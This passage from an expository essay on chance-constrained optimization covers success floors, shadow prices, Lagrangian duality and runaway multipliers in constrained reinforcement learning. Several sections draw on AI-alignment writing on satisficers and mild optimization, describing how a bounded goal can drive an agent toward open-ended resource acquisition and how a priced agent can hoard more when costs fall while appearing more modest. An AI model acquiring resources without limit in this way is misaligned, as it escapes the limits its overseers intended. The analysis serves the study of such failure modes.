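# The rising price of near-certain success: what an agent buys when its success-probability floor approaches one

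## Success floors, cost curves and shadow prices

A success floor is a minimum probability of success that someone sets for a task. An agent, which may be a person, a company or a piece of software, has several plans for doing the task, each with a cost and a probability of success. Under a floor of 99%, the agent looks for the lowest-cost plan that has at least a 99% probability of success. If the floor is p, the permitted probability of failure is δ = 1 − p, which is 1% in this example.

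This kind of problem arises wherever someone has promised reliability. An electricity distributor must install capacity before it knows what demand will be, and an ambulance service must place its vehicles before the calls come in. Deo and Murthy (2025) use both examples in *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, and ask how much capacity the distributor must add to halve its chance of having to cut customers off, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Near certainty, each equal increase in the probability of success often costs more than the last, with no obvious limit to how high the cost can rise.

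### The chance constraint

Operations researchers call a success floor a chance constraint. The idea began with the problem of scheduling heating oil production when demand depends on the weather, which Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958) took up in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*. Charnes and Cooper (1959) then presented the general method in *Chance-Constrained Programming*. According to a later survey by Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, the client was Standard Oil of New Jersey, and the first model treated the schedule as a game against nature, in which the company prepares for the worst weather within set limits. The game model fitted badly because weather has no "clairvoyant malevolence". The company's policy was to supply all demand, but it had failed to do so several times, and only emergency measures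 outside its control had relieved the shortage. The modelers therefore wanted a policy that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time".

Their definition is short. A chance constraint is the requirement that a condition hold with at least a prescribed probability. Cost enters separately, as the quantity to minimize. In Deo and Murthy's version, lightly simplified, the problem reads:

minimize c(x) subject to P(all service conditions hold under plan x) ≥ 1 − α

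Their α is the permitted failure δ.

Charnes and colleagues distinguish individual constraints, one for each condition, from a joint constraint on all the conditions together. If a task has ten independent parts and each part just meets its own 99% floor, the whole task succeeds only about 90% of the time. "Success" below means success on the whole task, so the floor is a joint constraint. The plan that must meet this floor can be a fixed list of purchases or a decision rule that tells the agent how to respond to what it observes along the way.

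### The cost curve and its slope

Hold the task and the available plans fixed, and let only the floor move. For every p there is a least cost of meeting it:

C(p) = the lowest cost among plans that succeed with probability at least p

The cost curve C(p) gives the lowest cost of any plan that succeeds with probability at least p. Raising the floor p can only rule plans out, so C never falls as p rises. The curve ends at the attainable maximum, the highest success probability any plan can achieve. For the oil company, this maximum was below one because some winters would have produced more demand than it could meet from its resources. If the floor is above the attainable maximum, no plan qualifies, and the agent needs a fallback rule for what to do instead.

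The shadow price λ is the slope of the cost curve at the floor, or the extra cost per unit of extra success probability. The term comes from economics. *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality*, a set of lecture notes from Queen Mary University of London, explains it with a firm that turns raw materials into goods. The shadow price of a material is what the firm would pay for one more unit, which equals the extra profit it would bring. Under a success floor p, the scarce resource is the allowed failure probability, δ = 1 − p. An agent with slightly more of it could use a lower-cost plan, and λ measures the saving per unit of δ, so λ = dC/dp = −dC/dδ.

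According to *Convex Optimization*, which calls λ the multiplier, tightening the constraint raises the cost greatly when λ is large, and loosening it saves little when λ is small.

A toy problem from another lecture, Stanford's *Duality* (2025), shows how such a price behaves. The goal is to maximize Y while keeping Y at or below both 2X and X + 1, X at or below 2, and both variables nonnegative. The lecturer then adds the limit X ≤ a and asks how much Y would increase if a were slightly larger. For a between 0 and 1, each extra unit of a adds two units of Y, so the price is 2. Between 1 and 2 the price is 1. Above 2 the new limit has no effect, so its price is zero. Below 0 the problem has no solution. Success floors have the same two extremes. A floor has a price of zero if the cheapest plan already exceeds it, and no price if it is above the attainable maximum, because no plan can meet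 it.

### An example with copies

Suppose a device costs 1 and fails one time in ten. The agent can buy several copies, which fail independently, and the task succeeds if at least one works. Engineers call this a parallel system, and the handbook of the US standards institute NIST calls it the "parallel or redundant model". The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560* gives its reliability as one minus the product of the separate failure probabilities, which is 1 − 0.1ⁿ for n of these devices.

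| Copies (total cost) | Success probability | Probability added by the last copy | Cost per unit of added probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 99% | 0.09 | 11 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.009 | 111 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 0.0009 | 1,111 |
| 5 | 99.999% | 0.00009 | 11,111 |
| 6 | 99.9999% | 0.000009 | 111,111 |

The last column is a rate per full unit of probability, the whole distance from impossible to certain, much like a speed in kilometers per hour for a trip that lasts a minute. Between the third copy and the sixth, the rate rises a thousandfold, while the total cost goes from 3 to 6. Every copy costs the same, but each removes nine tenths of the remaining chance of failure, so the next copy has less left to remove.

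The table simplifies the cost curve, which is a step function because copies can only be bought whole. A floor of 99.95% already requires four copies, which deliver 99.99%, so raising the floor to 99.96% costs nothing extra. The shadow price there is strictly zero, and at the edge of a step the slope is undefined. The last column divides the cost of each additional copy by the probability it adds, which is more useful for deciding whether another copy is worth buying.

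No finite number of copies meets a floor of exactly 100%, though adding copies can bring the success probability arbitrarily close to one.

These results assume that the copies fail independently. According to TU Delft's *System Reliability*, positive dependence between the components of a parallel system raises the probability that they all fail. If the copies always fail together, the probability of success cannot exceed 90%, however many the agent buys. Real systems have shared faults, in which a single cause defeats every copy at once, so the column of nines above is a best case.

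### Three agents that have reached 99.9%

Take three agents that differ only in what they aim for, and give each of them three copies of the device.

The floor agent wants to meet its 99.9% floor at the lowest cost. Three copies are enough, so it stops there. A fourth would raise its success probability but also add cost, and the agent has no reason to exceed the floor.

The priced agent has no floor. It maximizes λ times its success probability, minus cost, where λ is a number someone fixed in advance rather than a slope read off the curve. The fourth copy adds 0.0009 to the success probability and costs 1, so the agent buys it only if λ is above 1,111. With λ at 500, it stops at three copies, as the floor agent does. It stops at four with λ at 5,000 and at six with λ at a million. For any fixed λ, the agent eventually stops buying copies because the cost per unit of added probability exceeds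 λ.

The probability maximizer raises its success probability as far as it can, regardless of cost. It buys even the hundredth copy because each one still raises that probability, and it never stops buying if the supply of copies is unlimited.

Research on automated planning includes close analogues of the priced agent and the probability maximizer. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012), studied Markov decision processes, which are step-by-step planning problems where each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. Some states are dead ends, from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. One remedy is to charge a finite penalty D for ending up in one. In a one-shot choice such as buying copies, the agent then minimizes its cost plus D times its probability of failure, which is equivalent to maximizing D times its probability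 of success minus cost. D therefore plays the same role as λ. Their version also lets the agent give up and take the penalty D, which it does wherever the expected cost of reaching the goal is D or more.

If a dead end carries an infinite penalty and the agent cannot rule one out, every plan has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost cannot rank the plans. Kolobov and his coauthors propose ranking plans by their probability of reaching the goal, and using cost only to choose among plans that tie for the highest probability. Their cost measure counts only the runs that succeed. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes a variant that also counts the cost of failed runs, up to the point where the goal becomes unreachable.

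An agent of this type is slightly thriftier than a pure probability maximizer, because it chooses the less costly of two plans that are equally likely to work. In the copies example, cost never affects its choice, because no two numbers of copies give the same probability of success.

### Two meanings of "satisficer"

The floor agent resembles what the economist Herbert Simon called a satisficer. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes satisficing as behavior organized around an aspiration level rather than an optimum, and distinguishes it from an approximation to optimizing that takes less effort. The paper also examines a simple learning rule that scores each action by its share of past trials times its surplus or shortfall against the aspiration level. If the level is too high, the learner's exploration does not settle, so aiming for "good enough" guarantees stopping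 only when that level is attainable.

In writing about AI, "satisficer" refers to two different designs that are often confused. Stuart Armstrong distinguished them in a 2011 post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. One is an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set level. The other maximizes a capped utility function.

A commenter on the post distinguished the content agent from the capped maximizer using the goal of nine paperclips. The content agent uses min(E[paperclips], 9), the average number of paperclips capped at nine. The capped maximizer uses E[min(paperclips, 9)], which caps each outcome at nine before averaging. If both are offered a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, the average is ten, so the content agent can accept the gamble and treat its goal as met. The capped maximizer values the gamble at almost nothing and strongly prefers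 nine actual paperclips.

The capped maximizer looks sensible on that gamble, but the comparison reverses on a task that an agent either completes or does not. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, imagines an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Additional pink cars add no utility, but the AI's expected utility is the probability that at least one car is pink, so it ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance above one with a 0.999 chance, and any likelier plan above both. A capped maximizer with a yes-or-no goal and no cost term in its utility therefore maximizes its probability of success, because the cap does not limit how certain it tries to be.

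The two meanings had already been conflated in operations research. Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, analyzed a "P model" whose objective is to maximize probability, and interpreted it as a way to study Simon's satisficing. Under the definitions used here, an agent with only that objective is a probability maximizer. Another commenter on Armstrong's post made the general point that an agent that maximizes its chance of passing a utility threshold is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, with a new utility that equals 1 when the old one passes the threshold and 0 when it does not.

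The content agent is nearer to the floor agent, but it isn't required to minimize cost. Told to accept any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of a pink car, it may pick one with a 0.96 chance or one with a 0.99999999 chance, since, as Arbital points out, the latter is above 0.95 too. The floor agent must take the lowest-cost plan that qualifies, which gives it a basis for choosing between the modest plan and the extreme one. How much protection this gives depends on what the cost measure includes, since the agent has no reason to spare a resource to which the measure assigns no cost.

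### The question

Arbital also gives a condition under which an agent would use up all the energy in the universe: whatever outcome it expects, there is another that it prefers and that takes one more erg, a tiny unit of energy. The probability maximizer in the example meets that condition, with copies in place of ergs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Nate Soares have argued that even a bounded goal can push an AI system toward this kind of open-ended acquisition. Yet the floor agent faces the same cost curve, on which the price climbs toward infinity, and at a floor of 99.9999% it buys six copies and stops. What determines whether an agent facing such a curve ever stops buying?

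## Turning a floor into a price, and where the two part

In the example with copies, the agent with a 99.9% floor and the priced agent with λ at 500 both stopped at three devices. For almost any floor below the attainable maximum, some fixed price leads to the same plan, and much of the software that plans under a success floor searches for that price. But the match holds only for the task used to set the price. If costs or risks change afterwards, the two agents' plans diverge, and the priced agent can start buying far more than before.

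### From a constraint to a payment

To find the price, planners move the floor out of the list of requirements and into the quantity to minimize. The result is the Lagrangian, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange:

L = cost + λ × (p − success probability)

A plan that misses the floor incurs a surcharge of λ per unit of shortfall, and a plan that exceeds it earns a rebate at the same rate. For a fixed λ, the term λp is the same for every plan, so it doesn't affect which plan is best. Dropping it leaves cost minus λ times the success probability, which the priced agent minimizes. In effect, this agent receives a payment of λ whenever the task succeeds. In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) interpret the formula the same way for robots and other systems that must stay within a safe set of states. The controller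 minimizes expected cost and earns λ for remaining safe.

The best λ makes the minimum of L as large as possible. For any λ, this minimum is at most C(p), because the floor agent's plan meets the floor, so its L is at most its cost, C(p). If the best λ raises the minimum to C(p), strong duality holds, and solving the problem with a price gives the same cost as solving it with a floor. Otherwise there is a duality gap, and no price reproduces the floor exactly.

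### Remembering whether the task has failed

Success in a task with many steps can depend on all of them. A robot that must cross a room without entering a restricted area earns λ only if it stays out at every step. Dynamic programming, the usual method for such problems, works backward from the final step to find the best action in each state. It requires the state to contain everything that matters from then on. The robot's position alone is not enough, because its final position doesn't show whether it entered the restricted area on the way.

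Schmid and colleagues solve this by adding a flag to the state. The flag starts at 1, drops to 0 the first time the robot breaks the rule, and stays there. At the end the robot earns λ times the flag, whose expected value is the probability of success. For tasks with a target to reach, *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) uses three values: 0 for failed, 1 for still on course and 2 for arrived.

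Once the flag is at 0, the agent can't earn any more reward for success, so it minimizes cost for the rest of the run. The 2023 paper shows this in a simulated fishery, where the aim was to catch as much as possible over 100 time steps with at least a 75% probability that the stock never fell below 13 units. When the risk of a collapse is high, the optimal policy "tries to fish whatever remains". It catches about 130 units, compared with 122 under an older method that applies the penalty again at every step spent in violation. The policy meets the 75% floor, which doesn't limit what it does in the runs that fail.

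### Three plans and a coin toss

Suppose an agent has only three plans.

| Plan | Cost | Success probability | Extra cost per unit of added probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 90% | – |
| B | 3 | 98% | 25 |
| C | 10 | 99.5% | 467 |

A priced agent picks A if λ is below 25, B if λ is between 25 and about 467, and C if λ is higher. None of the plans succeeds with a probability of exactly 99%. An agent with a 99% floor that has to commit to one plan must take C, at a cost of 10.

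Now suppose the agent can choose at random before it starts, picking B with probability 1/3 and C with probability 2/3. Its success probability is 1/3 × 0.98 + 2/3 × 0.995 = 0.99, and its expected cost is 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 10 = 7.67. That is 2.33 less than always choosing C, which is more reliable than the floor requires.

The Lagrangian gives the same answer. At λ = 466.67, plan B has L = 3 + 466.67 × 0.01 = 7.67, plan C has L = 10 − 466.67 × 0.005 = 7.67, and plan A has L = 43. The lowest value equals the cost of the mixture, so strong duality holds. If the agent can't randomize, the maximum over λ of the lowest L is still 7.67, but the cheapest plan that meets the floor costs 10, which leaves a duality gap of 2.33.

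To see why this works in general, we can plot every plan as a point, with success probability on one axis and cost on the other. Random mixtures fill in the straight lines between the points, which removes any dents from the lower edge. The cost curve is then convex, meaning its slope never falls as p rises, and every point short of its upper end is a best choice at some price. Schmid and colleagues prove this for tasks with many steps and show that mixing two policies is always enough. In the copies example, if the agent can choose randomly between three copies and four, the steps in its cost curve become sloping lines, and the cost per unit of added probability becomes a true shadow price.

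At λ = 466.67, the priced agent is indifferent between B, C and every mixture of them, so the price alone doesn't guarantee 99% success. The agent may well choose B and succeed only 98% of the time. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* has a starker example. One action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, another costs 3 and always reaches it, and the penalty for failure is 4. Including the penalty, both have an expected cost of 3, so the agent has no reason to prefer the one that always works. The 2024 method of Schmid and colleagues uses the floor to break such ties. From the policies that are optimal at λ, it takes the one with the lowest expected cost before penalties and the one most likely to succeed, then mixes them in the proportion that just meets the floor.

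In *Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, Patil, Duarte and colleagues (2025) prove strong duality without the coin toss for systems where random disturbances act through the same channels as the controls and the objective penalizes control less in the noisier directions. For these systems, the best policy at each price is unique. The proof also assumes that the failure probability changes continuously with λ, which they conjecture holds under mild conditions.

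Whether a coin toss is acceptable depends on the task. In the three-plan example, a third of the runs use the 98% plan, and the 99% holds only as an average taken before the toss. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, give a case where the result looks perverse. An agent can do nothing, at no cost, and always fail, or it can try, at a cost of 1, and succeed half the time. With a floor of 25%, the only optimal policy is to toss a fair coin and try only if it lands heads. They propose counting only the cost of successful runs, so that failing deliberately no longer saves anything. Always trying then ranks as highly as any other policy. In their simulation of a delivery robot with a 60% floor, the standard policy sometimes abandons the delivery to save energy and otherwise takes a long, safe route. Under the new criterion, the average cost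 of a successful delivery fell from 21.8 to 19.7, though failures may cost more.

### How high the price can go

With the three plans, the price is zero for floors below 90%, then rises to 25 and then to 467, where it stays until the floor reaches the attainable maximum of 99.5%. At 99.5%, every λ above 467 leads to plan C, so the price has no single value. No plan meets a floor above 99.5%. A finite list of plans has only finitely many slopes, so the price can't grow without bound as the floor approaches the maximum. Unbounded growth requires an endless supply of better and more expensive plans, which the agent has with the copies.

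Even with an endless supply, the price at any particular floor is finite if some affordable plan beats that floor with room to spare. Suppose this plan costs c₁ and succeeds with probability p₁, which is above p, and let c₀ be the cost of the cheapest plan of all. Under strong duality, C(p) is the lowest value of L at the right λ, so it is no higher than the value of L for this plan:

C(p) ≤ c₁ − λ(p₁ − p)

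C(p) is also at least c₀. Combining the two gives a ceiling on the price:

λ ≤ (c₁ − c₀) / (p₁ − p)

For a floor of 99%, with plan C as the plan that exceeds the floor, the ceiling on the price is (10 − 1) / 0.005 = 1,800, well above the true price of 467. Schmid and colleagues use the same formula to start their search for λ, then halve the range of possible values at each step.

The ceiling becomes less informative about the price as the floor approaches the attainable maximum. At a floor of 99.49%, the ceiling is 90,000, but the price is still 467. A sharp rise in the ceiling is therefore not evidence of a sharp rise in the price.

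If no plan exceeds the floor, the floor is at or above the highest attainable success probability. When it is exactly at that maximum, a finite price may still work, as plan C shows, but not always. Schmid and colleagues describe a case where some plans come arbitrarily close to the floor at one cost, while the only plan that reaches it costs a fixed amount more. Whatever λ is, one of the cheaper plans falls short by so little that its surcharge is smaller than the extra cost, so the priced agent never chooses the plan that meets the floor.

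Raising λ still brings the agent closer to the highest attainable success probability. If the most reliable plan has a finite cost, the agent's distance from that maximum is at most the plan's cost divided by λ. With a cost of 10 and a λ of 10,000, the agent is within 0.001 of the maximum.

### Raising the price until the floor holds

Planners rarely know the cost curve in advance, so they look for λ by trial. In dual ascent, they work out the priced agent's best plan at the current λ and compare its success probability with the floor. They raise λ if the plan falls short and lower it, though never below zero, if the plan does better than it needs to:

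new λ = old λ + step size × (p − success probability)

Patil and colleagues use this rule and estimate the failure probability from simulated trajectories. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) updates the policy quickly and raises λ slowly until the constraint holds.

With the three plans, a floor of 99% and a step size of 10,000, the agent starts with λ at zero and picks A. A falls short of the floor by 0.09, which raises λ to 900. The agent then switches to C, which exceeds the floor by 0.005, so λ falls by 50 a round until it reaches 450. The agent then picks B, which raises λ to 550, and from then on λ cycles through 550, 500 and 450. In each cycle the agent uses C twice and B once, which is the mixture worked out above.

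With the floor at 99.9%, the agent switches to C once λ passes 467, but C is still 0.004 short, so λ rises by 40 every round, forever. With only three plans, this does no harm because the agent has no more reliable plan to switch to. The outcome is different if the list of plans is open-ended, for example if a shared fault caps the success probability at 99.5% and each additional copy takes the agent closer to that cap without reaching it. The rising λ then eventually justifies another copy, and then another, without end. An agent whose instructions mention only a floor therefore behaves more and more like a probability maximizer, unless a fallback rule stops the climb.

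### Runaway multipliers in practice

Climbing prices also occur in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error and researchers usually call the price, λ, a multiplier. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) trained simulated and real robots to minimize a penalty, such as control effort, while keeping the task reward above a lower bound. Such a robot is close to a floor agent. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the bound is a floor on the probability of success. An untrained robot misses the bound, so λ rises from the start. Bohez and colleagues warn that λ "can grow very large" and make learning unstable.

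Their remedy is to divide the whole objective by 1 + λ. The reward then has a weight of λ / (1 + λ) and the cost a weight of 1 / (1 + λ), so the numbers stay small. The ratio between the weights is still λ, so the agent's preferences don't change. Because λ could still grow indefinitely, the researchers also limit its range.

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) deliberately caused a runaway multiplier. For the first 7.5 million steps of training, they required a video-game character never to touch the ground, which was impossible. The multiplier kept climbing, the learning process diverged and performance collapsed. Training stayed stable when they rescaled the weights on the main task and the constraints to always sum to one. This fixes only the numerical problem, because most of the weight can still go to a constraint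 the agent is failing, leaving little for the main task.

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, cap the multiplier λ and double the cap whenever λ converges to it. If no policy could meet the floor, the doubling would never end. They rule this out by assuming some policy strictly satisfies the constraint, the same condition that keeps the multiplier finite in the derivation above.

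A rising λ can also be a sign that no policy can meet the floor. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives every state its own multiplier and shows that the multiplier goes to infinity in states from which no policy can satisfy the constraint. A multiplier of zero means the constraint has no effect in that state, and a finite positive one means it is binding. In a real training run, however, λ is always finite, so a large and rising value could mean that the floor is unreachable, or only that meeting it requires giving up a lot of reward and the agent is still learning.

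### When a large penalty works like an infinite one

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* gives a theorem that every task has a finite threshold for the dead-end penalty D, the counterpart of λ. For any D above the threshold, the agent's best policies are those that maximize the probability of reaching the goal, with cost as the tie-breaker. This is because even the smallest available loss of probability would add more expected penalty than it could save in cost. With plans A, B and C, the threshold is 467.

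Kolobov and his coauthors tried this on 21 benchmark problems. A penalty D of 500 was high enough in all of them, and solving them this way was at least ten times faster than treating failure as infinitely bad. They had no principled way to choose D beforehand, but found it easy to guess by inspecting the problem.

The theorem covers tasks with finitely many states and actions. Such a task has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a gap between the highest success probability and the next highest. With an unlimited supply of copies, there is no highest probability, so there is no threshold.

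The equivalence isn't exact, because the infinite-penalty criterion leaves out the cost of failed runs and the finite-penalty criterion includes it. The two can therefore rank equally reliable policies in opposite orders. The variant in *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* also includes that cost, so it matches the finite-penalty criterion more closely.

### Why a price does not transfer

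So far the task has stayed the same while planners looked for its price. Suppose an agent holds a reserve of size x against uncertain demand, each unit of reserve costs k, and the probability that demand exceeds the reserve is

(1 + x/s)⁻³

where s sets the scale of demand. A floor of 99.9% requires this probability to be at most 0.001, so 1 + x/s must be 10 and the floor agent holds 9s.

A priced agent adds to its reserve until the cost of another unit equals λ times the probability that the unit adds:

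k = λ × (3/s) × (1 + x/s)⁻⁴

For this agent to stop at 9s too, λ must be 10,000ks/3, or about 3,333ks. With λ fixed at that value, the two agents behave identically until something changes.

| Change | Floor agent's reserve | Priced agent's reserve | Priced agent's success probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9s | 9s | 99.9% |
| Reserves become 1,000 times cheaper | 9s | 55s | 99.9994% |
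| Reserves become 1,000 times more expensive | 9s | 0.8s | 82% |
| The scale of demand doubles | 18s | 14.8s | 99.83% |

When reserves become a thousand times cheaper, the floor agent still needs 9s, so its bill falls by the same factor. For the priced agent, (1 + x/s)⁴ rises from 10,000 to 10 million, so 1 + x/s goes from 10 to about 56 and the reserve grows from 9s to about 55s. Its bill falls from 9ks to 0.055ks even though it now holds six times as much of the resource, so anyone who watched only its spending would conclude that it had become more modest. As the unit cost approaches zero, the priced agent's reserve grows without limit.

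The priced agent has the advantage when costs rise. If reserves become a thousand times more expensive, the floor agent keeps buying 9s and pays a thousand times as much, unless it also has a budget. The priced agent cuts its reserve to 0.8s and accepts an 82% chance of success. That cut could be sensible or unacceptable, depending on why someone wanted 99.9%.

The price λ also depends on which events it applies to. In a robot test by Schmid and colleagues with a 90% success floor, the search settled on a λ of 12,645 when the price applied once per failed run, and 8,205 when it applied to every step in the restricted area. Using either λ in the other setup would miss the 90% target, even though the robot, room and success floor were the same.

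Choosing penalty weights by hand is hard even for a single task. Roy and colleagues tried seven weights per constraint in a navigation task and trained an agent on every combination. Two of the 49 agents trained with two constraints met both and performed well, but none of the 343 trained with three constraints met all three and performed well. A finer grid might have produced one that did, but the number of combinations grows sevenfold with each added constraint even on the coarse grid. They got better results by specifying how often each condition had to hold and letting training adjust the weights.

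The same approach repairs the reserve example. An agent that recalculates λ to reach 99.9% whenever costs or demand change is a floor agent again, and holds 9s no matter how cheap reserves become.

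## Working out how fast the price and the total cost rise

At a 99.9% floor, the reserve of 9s had a price of about 3,333ks. Raising the floor to 99.9999% increases the required reserve to 99s, so the total cost grows elevenfold while the price grows ten thousandfold. On some cost curves, the price goes to infinity while the total cost never exceeds a modest sum. Anyone who can write the failure probability as a function of spending can work out which kind of curve they face.

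### From failure probability to price

The calculation starts by writing the permitted failure δ as a function of the amount spent. Solving that equation for the amount spent gives the cost curve. Differentiating the cost with respect to δ and changing the sign gives the price λ.

Take the copies, each of which costs 1 and fails one time in ten. After n copies the failure probability is

δ = 0.1ⁿ

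Solving for n gives a cost of log₁₀(1/δ), and differentiating that gives

λ = 1 / (δ ln 10) ≈ 0.43/δ

This assumes the agent can buy fractions of a copy. Buying a whole second copy cut the failure probability from 10% to 1%, at a cost of 11 per unit of added success probability. The smooth price is 4.3 at 10% and 43 at 1%, so 11 is a kind of average over the step. If a copy costs c and fails with probability q, the smooth price is c / (δ ln(1/q)). Cheaper or more reliable devices lower the constant c / ln(1/q), but the price still rises in proportion to 1/δ.

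Reserves allow a shortcut. Let Q(p) be the p-quantile of demand, meaning the level that demand stays at or below with probability p. A reserve of Q(p) just meets the floor, so with a unit cost of k the cost curve is k × Q(p). Parzen (2004), in *Quantile Probability and Statistical Data Modeling*, starts from the fact that demand stays at or below its own p-quantile with probability p. Differentiating both sides gives

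f(Q(p)) × Q′(p) = 1

where f is the probability density of demand. The slope of the quantile is therefore one divided by the density, and the price is

λ = k / f(Q(p))

An extra unit of reserve helps only if demand lands within that unit, so where demand rarely lands, raising the probability of success even slightly takes a lot of reserve.

### Adding up the prices

To get back from the price to the total cost, integrate. If the agent starts at a failure probability of δ₀ and the price is Kδ⁻ᵃ, reducing the failure probability to δ costs an additional

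K (δ₀¹⁻ᵃ − δ¹⁻ᵃ) / (1 − a)

or K ln(δ₀/δ) if a is exactly 1. When a is below 1, the term containing δ vanishes as δ goes to zero and the total stays finite. When a equals 1, the total grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, so it has no limit but every tenfold cut in failure costs the same. When a is above 1, the total grows as 1/δ raised to the power a − 1.

The total cost can be infinite only if the price is unbounded, because a price that never exceeds M adds at most Mδ₀ on the way to certainty. An unbounded price doesn't guarantee an infinite total, since for any a between 0 and 1 the price becomes infinite at certainty while the total stays finite. If a shared fault keeps the highest attainable success probability below one, the same test works with δ as the remaining distance to that maximum.

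We can picture the test as repeatedly halving δ, where each halving has a cost proportional to δ¹⁻ᵃ. If a is below 1, each halving costs a fixed fraction of the one before, so the total stays finite even after infinitely many halvings. If a is above 1, the cost grows by a fixed factor with each halving, so the total grows without limit.

Statisticians sort probability distributions this way for other purposes. Parzen writes the density at the quantile, near the top of the distribution, as δᵃ times a factor that changes very slowly. He calls a the tail exponent, and describes a tail as short if a is below 1, medium if it equals 1, and long if it is above 1. For a reserve with a constant unit cost, a is also the exponent of the price. *Semiparametric Tail Index Estimation* (Holan and McElroy, 2007) gives an exponent of 0 for a uniform distribution, 1 for an exponential or normal one, and 1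 + 1/γ for a Pareto distribution, a power law whose tail falls as demand to the power −γ.

When the exponent is exactly 1, the slowly changing factor determines whether the total cost is finite. The total is infinite for a price of 1/δ but finite for a price of 1/(δ ln²(1/δ)), although the two prices are hard to tell apart over any range of floors that a planner is likely to examine.

### Four cost curves

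The copies have a = 1. A reserve against normally distributed demand looks similar at first. Suppose the agent already covers average demand and holds an additional reserve of z standard deviations, where a standard normal variable exceeds z with probability δ. With a standard deviation of σ, the cost is kσz and the price is

λ = kσ / φ(z)

where φ is the standard normal density. Near certainty φ(z) is close to δz, so the price is about kσ/(δz), which rises a little more slowly than 1/δ. The total rises roughly as the square root of 2 ln(1/δ), which has no limit but grows very slowly.

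Power-law demand is much more expensive. If demand exceeds x with probability (1 + x/s)^(−γ), the cost is ks(δ^(−1/γ) − 1) and the price is

λ = (ks/γ) × δ^(−1−1/γ)

With γ = 3, as in the earlier reserve example, a is 4/3.

The last curve is C = 10 − 9√δ. Its price is 4.5/√δ, so a is 1/2. A reserve has this cost curve if demand always falls between 1 and 10 and its density declines linearly to zero at 10. Demand rarely comes close to 10, which is why the price goes to infinity, but the total cost never exceeds 10 because demand never does.

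The table sets k, σ and s to 1 and γ to 3.

| Cost curve | Price at δ = 0.1 | Price at δ = 0.001 | Price at δ = 0.000001 | Total at δ = 0.1 | Total at δ = 0.001 | Total at δ = 0.000001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent copies | 4.3 | 434 | 434,000 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Reserve, normal demand | 5.7 | 297 | 202,000 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| Reserve, power-law demand | 7.2 | 3,333 | 33.3 million | 1.2 | 9 | 99 |
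| 10 − 9√δ | 14.2 | 142 | 4,500 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 9.991 |

At a 90% floor, the curve with the finite total has the highest price and by far the highest cost. By 99.9999%, it has the lowest price of the four curves, and the power-law reserve has by far the highest price and cost. The price at a moderate floor is therefore a poor guide to what happens near certainty.

The total cost also depends on how low the failure probability must be. *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Choi, Deo and colleagues, 2026) gives typical failure limits of about 10⁻⁴ for critical structures and power grids and 10⁻³ for bank defaults. *Optimization Under Rare Events* (Blanchet, Jorritsma and Zwart, 2024) mentions 10⁻⁵ for ultra-reliable 5G networks and 10⁻⁹ for some bridge and aircraft designs. At 10⁻⁹, the total cost is 9 for the copies, 6 for the normal reserve and 999 for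 the power-law reserve.

Deo and Murthy ask how much extra capacity an electricity distributor needs to halve a 1-in-1,000 chance of a shortage, which can also be read from these curves. With normal demand, the distributor needs 0.20 more, a 6% increase in the reserve it holds above average demand. With power-law demand, it needs 2.6 more, a 29% increase. If the distributor starts from a one-in-a-million chance instead, the next halving requires 0.14 more with normal demand and 26 more with power-law demand.

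A priced agent stops buying on all four curves. With λ at one million, it spends about 6.4 on copies, 5.1 on the normal reserve, 41 on the power-law reserve and just under 10 on the curve 10 − 9√δ. The probability maximizer never stops buying copies, normal reserve or power-law reserve. On the curve 10 − 9√δ, it stops after spending 10 because success is then certain.

### Many demands at once

Each of these curves involves one uncertain quantity or one kind of device. A distribution network must meet many demands, which may rise together, and can do so in many ways. Deo and Murthy prove that the calculation for a single reserve still gives the right growth rate under fairly broad conditions.

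The main assumption is that plans scale predictably. If a plan, such as a list of capacities, can meet certain combinations of demands, then multiplying it by tʳ lets it meet all of those combinations made t times as large. For capacities, r is 1, since doubling them all lets the network meet doubled demands. Cost must also scale in proportion to the plan.

The demands must have regular tails, either light or heavy. With light tails, the negative logarithm of the joint density grows like the size of the demands raised to the power γ, where γ is 2 for normal demand and 1 for exponential demand. With heavy tails, the joint density falls like a power of the size of the demands, and γ is the power-law index.

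Let Q(p) now be the quantile of whichever single demand has the heaviest tail. The theorem is that, as the floor p approaches one, the ratio between the two sides of this formula approaches one:

C(p) ≈ v × Q(p)ʳ

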